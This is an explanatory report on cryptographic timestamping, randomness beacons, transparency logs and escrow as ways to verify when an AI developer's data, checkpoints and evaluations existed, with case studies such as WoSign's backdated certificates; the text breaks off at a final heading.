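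Timestamp tokens show the order in which the authority issued them, which may differ from the order of the events. Suppose Anthropic had stamped its new scaling policy at 10:00 on 24 February and a record of the internal deployment of Mythos at 15:00. Outsiders would know the policy existed by 10:00, but the deployment could have happened at 9:00.

The authority's clock can also be wrong. Tech Newsday's *NIST warns of inaccurate internet time after atomic clock disruption* reports that a power outage on 17 December 2025 disrupted an atomic time scale at NIST, the US standards institute. NIST warned that several of its public time servers in Boulder might no longer have an accurate source. An authority that relied on those servers alone could have unknowingly signed wrong times. Comparing several time sources reduces this risk. Small errors hardly matter for a claim about events a month apart.

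### Linked timestamps

A bigger weakness is that the authority can put any time it likes in the timestamp it signs. Haber and Stornetta studied this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), ten years before the standard. They began with a service much like the one in RFC 3161, which receives a hash, adds the date and time, and signs the result. This keeps the document private and the service doesn't have to store anything, but clients must trust it to be honest. They then proposed two schemes meant to work even with a dishonest service.

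In the linked scheme, each certificate contains part of the one before it. For the *n*-th request, the service signs

*Cₙ* = (*n*, *tₙ*, *IDₙ*, *yₙ*, *Lₙ*)

where *tₙ* is the time, *IDₙ* identifies the client, *yₙ* is the hash the client sent, and *Lₙ* is the link to the previous request:

*Lₙ* = (*tₙ₋₁*, *IDₙ₋₁*, *yₙ₋₁*, H(*Lₙ₋₁*))

When the next request arrives, the service tells the previous client who sent it. A suspicious reader can then ask the sender for its certificate, which should contain *yₙ* and the hash of *Lₙ*. The reader can continue to later clients or follow the chain backwards.

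The service cannot prepare a certificate with a future date, because the certificate would have to contain hashes that other clients have not sent yet. To backdate one, it would have to change later certificates to include the new hash, but other clients already hold those certificates. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only possible fraud was a fake chain so long that even the most suspicious person checking it would give up.

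"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a distributed scheme that needs no central service. The client feeds its hash *y* into a public pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short input into a long, random-looking output. The output picks *k* other clients, who each sign the hash and the time. To get a false time signed, a cheat must find a hash that picks only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of all clients would sign a false time, finding such a hash takes about (1/*ε*)^*k* attempts. With half the clients dishonest and 100 signers, that is 2^100 attempts. With 90% dishonest, about 660 signers give the same protection.

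Haber and Stornetta noted that the cheat would also need a plausible document that produces the convenient hash. Salted commitments remove this obstacle, since the developer can keep the same document and change the salt until it gets a hash it wants. The protection then depends entirely on the number of witnesses. Getting hundreds of strangers to sign promptly is also harder than sending one request to a company.

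### A forked chain and a newspaper

The linked scheme was weaker than Haber and Stornetta had thought. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (Just, 1998) showed that one client and the service could together backdate a document without building a long fake chain.

On the invented timeline, the developer would begin the attack by having a worthless file stamped on 1 March. The service tells the previous client in the chain that the developer came next. In mid-April the developer adds new web pages to a dataset and wants the result dated to March. The service issues a second certificate with the worthless file's date and place in the chain, but with the new dataset's hash. The chain now has a fork, and the service attaches new requests to the false branch, or to both.

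A reader who follows the chain backwards from the false certificate reaches the earlier client, whose record correctly names the developer as the next client. A reader who follows it forwards finds genuine clients with genuine files. The only oddity is a six-week gap after the false certificate, which the scheme does not forbid. The reader would discover the fraud by trying to connect the false certificate to a genuine one from later in March, because no path joins them, but the original procedure does not require this check.

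The fix is to publish the state of the chain somewhere the service cannot change it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggested this in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992). Their proposed service combines all requests from a set period in a Merkle tree and prints the root in a newspaper, which libraries then keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on distributed computing, shows a Surety hash in a 2018 issue of *The New York Times* and explains that each hash combines the new tree's root with the previous hash.

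A reader now checks a timestamp by recomputing the path from the file to the printed value. The false certificate fails this test if the service printed a value between 1 March and mid-April. Mike Just pointed out that publication turns the scheme into a different one, in which readers apparently no longer need to contact other clients.

A reader who distrusts the service can rely on the newspaper's date instead. If the developer stamps its dataset on 2 March and the value is printed in the 8 March paper, the reader can tell that the dataset existed by 8 March, more than three weeks before the benchmark appeared.

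### OpenTimestamps

Todd, a Bitcoin developer, announced OpenTimestamps in 2016. It uses Bitcoin instead of the newspaper. Bitcoin's public record is a chain of blocks, each containing the hash of the previous one. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, and changing an old block would mean redoing the computation for that block and every later one.

The developer's software hashes the file, mixes in a random value for privacy and sends the result to public servers. About once a second, each server combines everything it has received in a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar server. The calendar server is meant to record the root in Bitcoin within a reasonable time and keep the proof available. The developer gets a receipt within about a second, but this timestamp is incomplete and still depends on the calendar server. A few hours later, the developer can download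 the complete proof and should keep a copy.

The complete proof is a list of simple operations that add bytes before or after a value and hash the result. They lead from the file's hash through the servers' trees to a Bitcoin transaction, and then to the 80-byte header of a block. A reader with a copy of the Bitcoin chain can repeat the operations and check whether they end in the right header. The servers can fail to deliver the proof, but they cannot forge a date because the proof depends only on Bitcoin.

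Merkle trees let one transaction cover any number of files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used the system to timestamp 750 million files. A developer that wants to choose later which data manifest to reveal could also use it to get genuine timestamps for all four alternatives in the earlier example on the same day, for free.

Each block header contains a time, which the miner sets. Todd says this time is accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. Lopp's *Bitcoin Timestamp Security* explains the two rules that limit the error. Other computers reject a block if its time is more than two hours ahead of their own clocks, or if it is not later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks, which is normally about an hour in the past.

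The rule against block times that are too early is looser than the rule against times that are too late, as a contributor to the Bitcoin developers' mailing-list discussion *How accurate are the Bitcoin timestamps?* observed. This matters when a block is used to set the latest date a file could have been created, because a block time that is too early makes the file look older than it is. But to hold back the median of the last eleven block times, miners would have to produce six of those blocks. By Lopp's estimate, a miner with 1% of the network's computing power would wait about 43,000 years to do this once, and doing it continuously would take about 55% of the power. Readers can also compare the time in a block's header with independent records such as bitcoin-data's *Bitcoin Block Arrival Time Dataset*, which lists when volunteers' computers received each block.

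A one-day error in the frozen dataset's date is harmless. A developer would need an RFC 3161 token to date two steps taken on the same afternoon, and it can easily get both kinds of timestamp for the same hash.

### Why a timestamp cannot show that a file is new

None of these methods can show that a file's content was created after a given date, because the developer can hold back a file from May and have it stamped in June. Haber and Stornetta therefore wrote that a timestamp should count only as evidence that a document has not been backdated.

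Linking timestamps in a chain does not prove which of two documents was created first. Buldas, Laud and colleagues point out in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* that if one document comes before another in the chain, the first existed when the service made the second one's link. The second document may still be older than the first. A better timestamping service could not change this, because it learns of a file only when the client sends the hash.

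Haber and Stornetta described one exception, in which stamping is part of creating the record. A telephone switch could require data from the previous call before it connects the next one, which would set both an earliest and a latest possible time for each call. A developer's files don't pass through such a switch, so an unpredictable value has to come from elsewhere.

### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a public source of random values. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a beacon that publishes 512 random bits about once a minute, with a timestamp and a signature. Each output, or pulse, also contains a hash of earlier ones, so NIST cannot secretly change an old value. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) lists several uses for a beacon, including proving that a computation "could not have been started before" a particular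 time.

This proof fails if the operator computes pulses in advance and gives them to the developer. Kelsey and colleagues therefore let the operator insert unpredictable values from outside, such as the result of a public lottery. Nobody can compute a pulse containing such a value, or any later pulse, before the value is known.

The drand beacon spreads trust over many operators, called the League of Entropy, whose network had 23 computers in October 2023 (drand, 2023). Each operator holds a share of a secret key, and when enough of them sign a round, their signatures combine into one random value. Cloudflare, a member of the League, explains that anyone can check the value against a single public key. A few dishonest operators cannot learn a value early, but a large enough group could compute future values in secret. A cautious developer can hash a drand value together with a NIST pulse,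 which gives a result nobody could have predicted if at least one of the two was unpredictable.

Bitcoin block hashes are also unpredictable. A block's stated time can be up to two hours too late, so subtracting two hours gives a safe earliest date. A miner can discard a block with an unwanted hash, which could bias a random draw but does not make the published hash any older.

An outside reviewer can instead send the developer a nonce. This is simple and convinces the reviewer completely, but everyone else has to trust that the reviewer did not give the developer the nonce earlier than claimed.

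### Making the value shape the work

A beacon value in a file sets an earliest date for the file, but not for the results in it. Suppose the developer secretly runs its evaluation in May and later copies the beacon value for noon on 5 June into the first line of the results file. Nobody could have computed this file's hash before noon on 5 June, so the earliest-date bound on the file is correct, even though the scores in it are from May.

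The bound covers only what the developer had to compute from the value, such as a digital signature. Buldas and colleagues describe a signer who has a random number timestamped, adds that timestamp to a document, signs the document and has the signature timestamped. The signer must have signed between the two timestamps, because the signature depends on the first and the second depends on the signature, but the text of the document may be years old. This method would suit the formal approval of a release, where the relevant date is that of the signature.

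To date an evaluation, the value has to influence the tests. Kelsey and colleagues recommend a procedure for random audits that the developer could adapt:

1. On 4 June, it publishes the hash of a plan that names the checkpoint, a pool of 10,000 questions, a program that draws 200 of them, and the pulse it will use (noon on 5 June).
2. When the pulse appears, it hashes the pulse together with the hash of the plan to get a seed.
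3. The program turns the seed into 200 question numbers, and the developer runs the checkpoint on those questions.

Once the developer reveals the plan, anyone can repeat the draw, provided the program always gives the same output for the same seed. The plan should also cover what happens if the beacon fails at noon.

The plan has to name the pulse because a developer could otherwise choose from 1,440 pulses a day. If it already had the checkpoint's answers to the whole pool, it could score the draw from each pulse and report the best one. With a true accuracy of 60%, the best of 1,440 draws would overstate accuracy by about eleven percentage points on average. For users who do not publish a plan beforehand, Kelsey and colleagues recommend the noon pulse as a default, so that any other choice needs an explanation.

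Even with a fixed pulse, this procedure shows only that the developer selected the questions after noon on 5 June. If the developer already had the pool on its computers, it could have run all 10,000 questions in May, using fifty times as much computation as the sample required, and then looked up the 200 answers it needed. An outsider could prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the pulse appears. That secrecy would then establish the earliest date the questions could have been run, and the beacon would only make the draw fair.

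The developer can also use the seed to generate the model's answers. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a number derived from the seed can control these choices for every question. The developer could not have produced those exact answers before the pulse unless it had guessed the seed. This works better for long written answers than for multiple choice, where most seeds give the same letter. Someone with access to the weights must rerun some of the questions to confirm that the seed leads to the recorded answers, but small differences between machines can change a long answer even with the same seed.

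Such a run dates only itself, and the developer may have done others in May.

### Dating the frozen data

To support the claim about frozen data, the developer has to timestamp the dataset, and the benchmark's writers have to include a beacon value in the benchmark. A beacon value in the developer's own archive would show only that the archive was finished on or after a certain day.

Suppose the writers generate programming problems with a published program, seeded with the beacon value from noon on 20 March. The numbers and conditions in the problems depend on that value, so nobody could have collected these problems before then.

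| Evidence | What it establishes | Use for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on the dataset's root, 2 March | The developer had the archive by 2 March | The latest-date bound on the data |
| Beacon value of 20 March as the seed for the questions | The questions are no older than 20 March | The earliest-date bound on the benchmark |
| Timestamp on the benchmark, 1 April | The questions existed by 1 April | None, because they could have been circulating in February |
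| Beacon value of 28 February in the data archive | The developer completed the archive after that value appeared | None |

The first two rows are enough. The checker must also rerun the writers' program, since a seed that had no effect on the questions would prove nothing. A beacon is less useful for questions that people write by hand, because it could choose the topics but the writers might have old questions on every topic. Questions about events in late March work better in this case.

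The developer should get tokens from two authorities and a complete OpenTimestamps proof on 2 March, because it cannot get them later. With this evidence, a reader can be confident that the archive does not contain the benchmark's questions, except by coincidence. The evidence does not show that the developer trained the model only on this archive.

### Stolen keys, collusion and old signatures

Anyone with a timestamping authority's private key can forge an RFC 3161 token. A thief could sign a token in June and date it 2 March, and the signature would be valid. A dishonest authority could do the same for a paying client. The risk is realistic, since WoSign, which issued website certificates, backdated some of them in 2016.

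Adams and colleagues require an authority to revoke its certificate if its signing key is stolen. Readers can then no longer trust any token signed with that key, so honest clients may lose their evidence. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which may help to separate genuine tokens from forged ones. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, since a forger would then have to steal or buy both keys. Timestamps that readers can trace to a newspaper or a Bitcoin block do not depend on a secret key.

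An authority also routinely replaces its keys. If it revokes an old certificate and gives a harmless reason, such as a replacement, its earlier tokens remain valid. If it gives no reason, readers must reject them all. Certificates also expire, and Pinkas and colleagues warn that readers may then be unable to establish a token's validity without further measures.

Hash functions can weaken too. If someone finds a way to make a second file with the same hash as an old one, the old timestamp fits both files. To prevent this problem, the holder can have the old evidence stamped again with a new key or a stronger hash function before the old key or hash function fails. The new timestamp shows that the old timestamp already existed when nobody could have forged it.

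In 1991 Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing only the certificate. A year later, Bayer and colleagues corrected this, explaining that the new timestamp must cover both the document and its certificate. If it covers only the certificate, only the old hash ties the document to its date, and someone who can break that hash can substitute another document. To renew its timestamp, the hypothetical developer must therefore hash the whole dataset again with the new hash function, which it can do only if it has kept the data.

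### Dates that anyone can edit

Most dates that developers and critics cite come from ordinary computer records. A file's owner can change its modification date with one command, and copying the file or changing the computer's clock can alter it by accident. A publisher can rewrite the date at the top of a web page. A snapshot in a public web archive, like ConductAtlas's capture of Anthropic's policy page, shows that the text existed by the capture date. If the archive has its snapshots timestamped, even the archive cannot alter them later without detection.

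Most software teams record changes to their code with a program called git. Each saved change, or commit, contains the hash of the previous one, so a git history is a hash chain, and each commit must have been made after the one whose hash it contains. The dates are less reliable, because git takes them from the user's computer and the user can set them to anything. The owner of a repository can also rebuild the whole history with new dates. This changes every hash from the first altered commit onwards, but only someone who had kept an old hash would notice.

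A timestamp on the latest commit corrects much of this. It covers the entire earlier history too, because the commit's hash depends on every commit before it. If the developer had timestamped its training code on 20 May, any later change to the history before that date would produce a hash that no longer matched the timestamped one.

Haber and Stornetta suggested applying this idea to all of a company's records. Each evening, the company would put the hashes of the day's documents in a log and have only the log timestamped. The company cannot know in advance which documents will matter in a dispute, and by the time it finds out, it is too late to change them. The invented developer would then have dated records of its data, checkpoints and test results, even if it had not foreseen a dispute about a benchmark. An employee could still leave an embarrassing test result out of that day's log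 without making the timestamp any less valid.

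## Append-only logs and escrowed records

Separate timestamps do not show how many commitments a developer has made. A developer could timestamp four data manifests on 2 March and reveal only one of the timestamp tokens in July. An append-only log partly solves this problem by putting commitments in one public, numbered sequence that its operator can extend but cannot secretly change. Even a public commitment is of little use if the developer loses the file behind it or refuses to disclose it. Escrow addresses this by placing the records with a third party.

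### How a log grows

The entries of a log are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and each new entry adds a leaf. At short intervals the operator signs a tree head, which states the number of entries and the current root. (Some log software calls a tree head a checkpoint, which has nothing to do with a model's weights.)

Take a log with the same four leaves as the earlier dataset tree, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, whose pairs hash to *p* and *q* and whose root is *R*₄. Two more entries arrive, with the hashes *e* and *f*. The operator computes *r* = H(*e* ‖ *f*) and the new root

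*R*₆ = H(*R*₄ ‖ *r*)

An inclusion proof lets readers check against the signed root that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, the proof now consists of *d*, *p* and *r*.

A consistency proof shows that the new tree contains all the old tree's entries in the same order. Someone who kept *R*₄ from last week needs only *r*, because hashing the two together must give *R*₆. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four entries, it could not find a value of *r* that passes this check. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old tree's number of entries is not a power of two, but it is still about as short as an inclusion proof.

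Whoever adds an entry gets a receipt with the entry's number, its inclusion proof and the signed tree head. A reader can check the receipt without contacting the log. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda used about 250 lines of code to add such a log to a small service that hands out encryption keys.

### What the numbering adds

Suppose the hypothetical developer registers its commitments in a public log that many companies use:

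| Entry | Registered | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 5,210 | 2 March | Root of the pretraining data |
| 6,874 | 20 May | Training code and the rule for choosing a checkpoint |
| 7,033 | 2 June | Chosen checkpoint |
| 7,051 | 4 June | Evaluation plan |
| 7,120 | 13 June | Evaluation results |

Anyone can download the log and search it for the developer's name. If the developer had registered four data manifests, the log would contain four entries, and the developer would have to explain three of them. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from its register of software flaws. If the register were an append-only log, readers could check this promise, because removing a hash would make the next consistency proof fail.

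The numbers also show the order of commitments that arrive in the same second, since the one registered first has the lower number. Like timestamps, they show only the order of registration, and the developer may have made the files in a different order.

Valsorda writes that append-only logs "are useless without monitoring". In software, the owners of the names in the log have the best reason to monitor it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes how a package maintainer can get an alert as soon as an unexpected version appears under the package's name, which suggests that somebody has stolen the maintainer's credentials. An AI developer would have the same reason to watch for forged entries but no reason to report its own surplus entries, so benchmark writers, regulators or journalists would have to look for those.

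A public log could also let competitors count a developer's checkpoints or notice that it had registered a new evaluation plan. Valsorda's log limits such leaks by storing only hashes and putting email addresses through a verifiable random function. A developer could hide its project names in a similar way, but it would then have to help outsiders find the entries that belong together.

### Split views and witnesses

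A dishonest developer that runs its own log can show reviewers a version with one data manifest and critics a version with a different one. Each group gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each version is a well-formed log. The two groups would discover this deception, called a split view, if they compared tree heads, but they may never do so.

Log witnesses compare versions of a log on readers' behalf. A witness stores the last tree head it signed for each log it follows. When the operator presents a new head, the witness requests a consistency proof from the old one and countersigns only if the proof is correct. If the witness has signed a head from the version shown to reviewers, the operator cannot give it a valid consistency proof for a conflicting version shown to critics. Readers refuse any tree head that lacks enough countersignatures.

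If readers accept the signatures of any three out of ten witnesses, monitors must require at least eight. Otherwise, the operator could show readers a version signed by three witnesses and show monitors a different version signed by the other seven, without any witness breaking its rule. With eight signatures, at least one witness would have to sign both versions, because 3 + 8 is more than 10. The countersignatures also carry a time. Valsorda added a check on this time after publishing the design, because an operator could otherwise hide recent entries by giving monitors an old tree head.

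A witness needs few resources because it does not read the log's entries. *Certificate Transparency*, by the network operator IPng, reports that IPng's witness handled 50,000 logs in a load test. That witness is for staging, the last stage of testing before real use, and IPng is still building its production version. According to Transparency.dev, Google's log team also runs staging witnesses and is preparing one for production. A developer could get countersignatures for a log today, but the network of witnesses is still young.

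### Three working systems

Certificate Transparency, which Google invented, records the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. It is in daily use, and its operators are moving to newer software. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists two current production logs, Sycamore and Willow, and a plan to retire the organisation's older ones. Operators cannot quietly correct mistakes in a log. IPng retired one of its logs in September 2025 and planned a replacement after a software bug put wrong data at two entries in the log's tree.

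Rekor is the public log in which the signing service Sigstore records signatures, including those on models. Sigstore has built a second version that is cheaper to run and is in production for those who choose it. *Rekor v2 GA* described a plan to move users to version 2 automatically, but Sigstore has since dropped that plan. It now says that version 1 will remain the default for the foreseeable future, because version 2 breaks some older programs and the coming change to quantum-resistant signatures will cause such breakage again.

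Version 2 of Sigstore's log no longer returns a signed time with its proofs, so Sigstore's programs get one from a separate timestamp authority. The developer needs to keep both the log's proof and the authority's token. It should save them the day it makes the log entry, because Sigstore plans to replace each version 2 log after a while and close the old one to new entries. Sigstore also promised to add witnessing to version 2 "soon".

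SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is a general design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) compare registering a statement with having it notarised. The RFC Editor published the final text as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. A companion standard for how programs should communicate with a SCITT service was still a draft late that month (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*).

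Under SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Each statement names its issuer and its subject. A developer could use the same subject for everything it registers about a model, so that readers could collect the whole series. The statement can contain a hash instead of the file. The service must also register its admission rules in its log, which prevents it from changing them in secret.

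Under the standard, readers cannot assume that entries appear in the order in which issuers signed them, unless the service promises this. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others, so readers should accept a statement only if it has a receipt from a service they trust. A regulator could adopt the same rule and disregard any evaluation plan that a developer had not registered before the test.

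### The WoSign certificates

In 2016 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used log timestamps to disprove a company's claim about when it had signed certificates. Certificate authorities sign the certificates that identify websites, and from 1 January 2016 their common rules banned new certificates based on the ageing SHA-1 hash. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later. But *WoSign and StartCom*, Mozilla's report on its investigation, explains that the authority writes the start date itself. An authority could therefore evade the ban by writing a date in December 2015.

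WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdated certificates. An early clue came from StartEncrypt, an automatic service of the Israeli authority StartCom, which WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date* quotes a message of 1 July 2016 in which Christiaan Ottow told Mozilla's forum that users of the service could choose which authority signed their certificates. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a researcher changed this setting and got two SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, both dated 20 December 2015.

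The firmest evidence came from Certificate Transparency. An authority can send a certificate's content to a log before signing the final version. The log returns a signed timestamp, and the authority embeds it in the certificate. Because the final signature covers the timestamp, the authority cannot have signed before the log issued it. This gives an earliest-date bound on the certificate. Mozilla found six certificates whose timestamps contradicted their dates, given here in China time:

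| Website | Date on the certificate | Log timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |
| puxbao.com | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |
| modai.cc | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |
| yffsc.com | 20 December 2015 | 4 January 2016 |
| congfubao.com | 20 December 2015 | 5 January 2016 |
| my.xbniao.com | 20 December 2015 | 18 January 2016 |

All six certificates had false dates, but only the timestamps from January prove a breach of the ban, because WoSign was still allowed to sign SHA-1 certificates on 31 December. The gaps between the stated dates and the embedded timestamps ran from 10 to 28 days. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this type with embedded timestamps, and for all the others the gap was at most 51 hours, usually under three hours.

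The other certificates had no embedded timestamps, so Mozilla had to rely on statistical evidence. WoSign used a template with a fixed expiry date for some of its SHA-1 certificates, and staff seem to have issued these by hand. The certificates' start times fell within Chinese office hours, with a dip at lunch. But 62 of them, including the six in the table, were dated Sunday 20 December 2015, with times spread around the clock. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that employees had worked a 24-hour shift that day. Some of the websites also had a newer SHA-256 certificate from 2016. For congfubao.com, the log timestamps in the two certificates were 17 seconds apart.

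In another case, Tyro, an Australian payments company, still needed a SHA-1 certificate when its old one expired on 7 June 2016. A new one from StartCom appeared in a log the next day, with a start date of 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade. The log entry showed only that the certificate existed by 8 June, so Tyro could have bought it in December and kept it for almost six months. Mozilla inferred backdating from the timing, the upgrade and a combination of technical features that it had seen in only one other StartCom certificate, a companion for Tyro's test site.

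WoSign at first conceded that it had wrongly issued eight certificates, blamed delays and bugs, and insisted that the others were genuine. On 7 October it admitted to 64 backdated certificates, some issued intentionally and some through bugs that triggered the same process, as Markham (2016) told Mozilla's forum in *WoSign*. That total matches Mozilla's 62 plus the two for Tyro, although Mozilla's list of issues gives about 67. WoSign's chief executive, who had approved the Tyro certificates, was to lose the post.

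Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced on 24 October that Firefox, starting with version 51, would reject WoSign and StartCom certificates with a start date after 21 October 2016. This rule again relied on dates the companies wrote themselves, so Mozilla added that it would immediately and permanently withdraw all trust if it found more backdating. It also stopped accepting audits from WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. A week later, Whalley (2016) announced in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* that Google Chrome would no longer trust the two companies. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) scheduled the complete removal of their old root certificates for January 2018.

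The case is encouraging for checking claims about order, but the conditions were favourable. Investigators could search a public archive of certificates for patterns, and browser makers could threaten the company's whole business. Even so, the log proved backdating for only six of 64 certificates, because Chrome at the time rewarded embedded timestamps only in the type of certificate these six were. Mozilla's report therefore proposed readmitting the companies only if they embedded timestamps from at least two independent logs in every certificate. An AI developer could date its release approval in the same way, by including a log's receipt for the evaluation plan in the signed approval.

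### What to deposit

The smallest deposit is a list of hashes. A checkpoint with a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. To resume training from it, the developer also needs the optimizer state (running averages and more precise copies of the weights), which brings the total to about 14 terabytes. The SHA-256 hashes of 200 such checkpoints take up 6.4 kilobytes, compared with 2.8 petabytes for the checkpoints themselves.

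| Deposit | Approximate size | What a reviewer can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of 200 checkpoints | 6.4 kB | Confirm that a file the developer hands over is the original | The developer may lose or withhold the file |
| Encrypted training log | 1 GB for 500,000 steps at 2 kB each | Read the settings, data order and test results | The holder cannot tell whether the contents are true or complete |
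| Full checkpoints, weights only | 400 TB | Run new tests on old versions | A thief could steal the model |
| Full checkpoints with optimizer state | 2.8 PB | Also rerun parts of the training | Same, with more to store and move |

Sending this much data is manageable for a company that trains such models, but persuading the developer to let the files leave its premises is harder. Spread over the 80 days from 1 March to 20 May, 2.8 petabytes is 35 terabytes a day, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about eight hours.

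As a compromise, the developer can keep the checkpoints and periodically prove that it still has them. It divides each checkpoint into 4-kilobyte blocks, makes them the leaves of a Merkle tree and deposits the root with the escrow holder. Every month, the holder requests 100 random blocks with their membership proofs. A developer that had lost 5% of the blocks would pass with a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The response is about half a megabyte and reveals almost nothing about the model. These checks detect a loss early but cannot force the developer to cooperate in a dispute.

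If an AI developer cannot produce a checkpoint, outsiders cannot tell whether it lost the checkpoint or is withholding it. Valsorda faced the same problem in the key service, which logs only hashes of keys. If the operator lost an original key, it could appear to be hiding a malicious one, so the program saves the original before it adds the hash to the log. An AI developer should likewise store a checkpoint safely before it registers the hash.

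### Protecting old entries from later tampering

An encrypted log on the developer's own computers needs protection between deposits. Schneier and Kelsey described a method in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). The logging computer and a trusted holder start with the same secret key, *A*₁. For each entry *j*, the computer derives an encryption key from *Aⱼ*, encrypts the entry to get *Eⱼ*, and then, in a slightly simplified form, computes

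*Yⱼ* = H(*Yⱼ₋₁* ‖ *Eⱼ*)

*Zⱼ* = MAC(*Aⱼ*, *Yⱼ*)

*Aⱼ₊₁* = H(*Aⱼ*)

The value *Yⱼ* chains the entries together. *Zⱼ* is a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. The computer then erases *Aⱼ* and keeps only *Aⱼ₊₁*. An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds the key *A*₅₀₀ and can forge entries from then on. But nobody can run the hash backwards to get *A*₄₉₉, so the intruder cannot read the earlier entries or replace them without detection, a property called forward security. The holder, who still has *A*₁, can recompute every key and check the whole log.

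An intruder can still delete the most recent log entries and pretend that the computer stopped recording. If the computer regularly logged a "still running" entry and sent a copy to the escrow holder, the copies would reveal the gap.

For order claims, however, outsiders mainly need to guard against the developer itself. Forward security protects the March entries from an executive who decides in June to change them, provided that the computer really erased its old keys. But a developer that planned the deception from the start could secretly keep a copy of *A*₁ and later rewrite the entire log. Sending each day's *Yⱼ* to a public log covers this case as well, since the developer would then have to match values that others already hold.

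### Splitting the key

If the developer doesn't want any single holder to be able to read its log, it can encrypt the deposit and split the decryption key by the method in Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and gives each holder one of the points *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 17 and *f*(3) = 22 on the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x*. Any two holders can work out the line from their points and read the key from its value at *x* = 0. A holder with only one point can't, because lines through that point can give any key. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three of five holders, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line.

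If any three of five holders can open the deposit together, it survives the loss of two holders, and two corrupt holders cannot open it. This works only if the holders are independent. In the 1990s the US government planned to split the keys of the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones, between two federal agencies. This did little to reassure people who feared government surveillance.

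### Who holds the deposit and what opens it

A commercial escrow agent has experience with contracts and storage, but the developer usually pays it. A government institute can have legal powers and secure buildings, but foreign developers may not trust it and a new administration may change its instructions. A nonprofit evaluator understands the records best, but it may depend on the developer for access to the next model. Splitting the key among all three would balance these weaknesses fairly well.

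Escrowing full checkpoints requires stronger security. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, where inspectors could rerun part of a declared training job. They call this "a tall order". They were considering treaties between states, with national intelligence services as the likely attackers, so a deposit that only has to satisfy one country's regulator could be simpler.

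The contract should tie the opening of the records to events the holder can observe, whereas Anthropic's 30-day period starts with an internal determination. The hypothetical developer could agree that the holders will open the evaluation records to a reviewer if the developer has not published its results by 1 August, if a court or regulator orders it, or if the developer becomes insolvent. It could also agree to one random opening a year, so that it doesn't know in advance which records someone will read.

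Software buyers have used escrow for decades. The vendor deposits its source code with an agent, which releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Deposits are often defective. Iron Mountain, long a major escrow agent, reported that about 97% of the deposits it had analysed were incomplete and that about three-quarters needed more input from the vendor before anyone could build the program. These figures may overstate the problem, because Iron Mountain sold such checks and customers may have ordered them for deposits they already doubted. Still, a reviewer needs to decrypt a sample of an AI developer's deposit on the first day and try to use it.

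Clinical-trial registration is closer to an order claim. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced they would require researchers to register trials before enrolling the first patient. Registration fixes the primary outcome, the main measure of success, before anyone sees the results. Similarly, the 20 May rule fixes how the invented developer will choose a checkpoint.

Compliance with trial registration has been mixed. Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 published trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009). Only 147 had a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended. In 46 of those, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Registration made the changes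 visible but had not stopped journals from publishing the papers.

Registration also seems to have changed behaviour. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when registration became the norm for such trials, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, against 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed in those years, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

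### Breaches, late entries and false records

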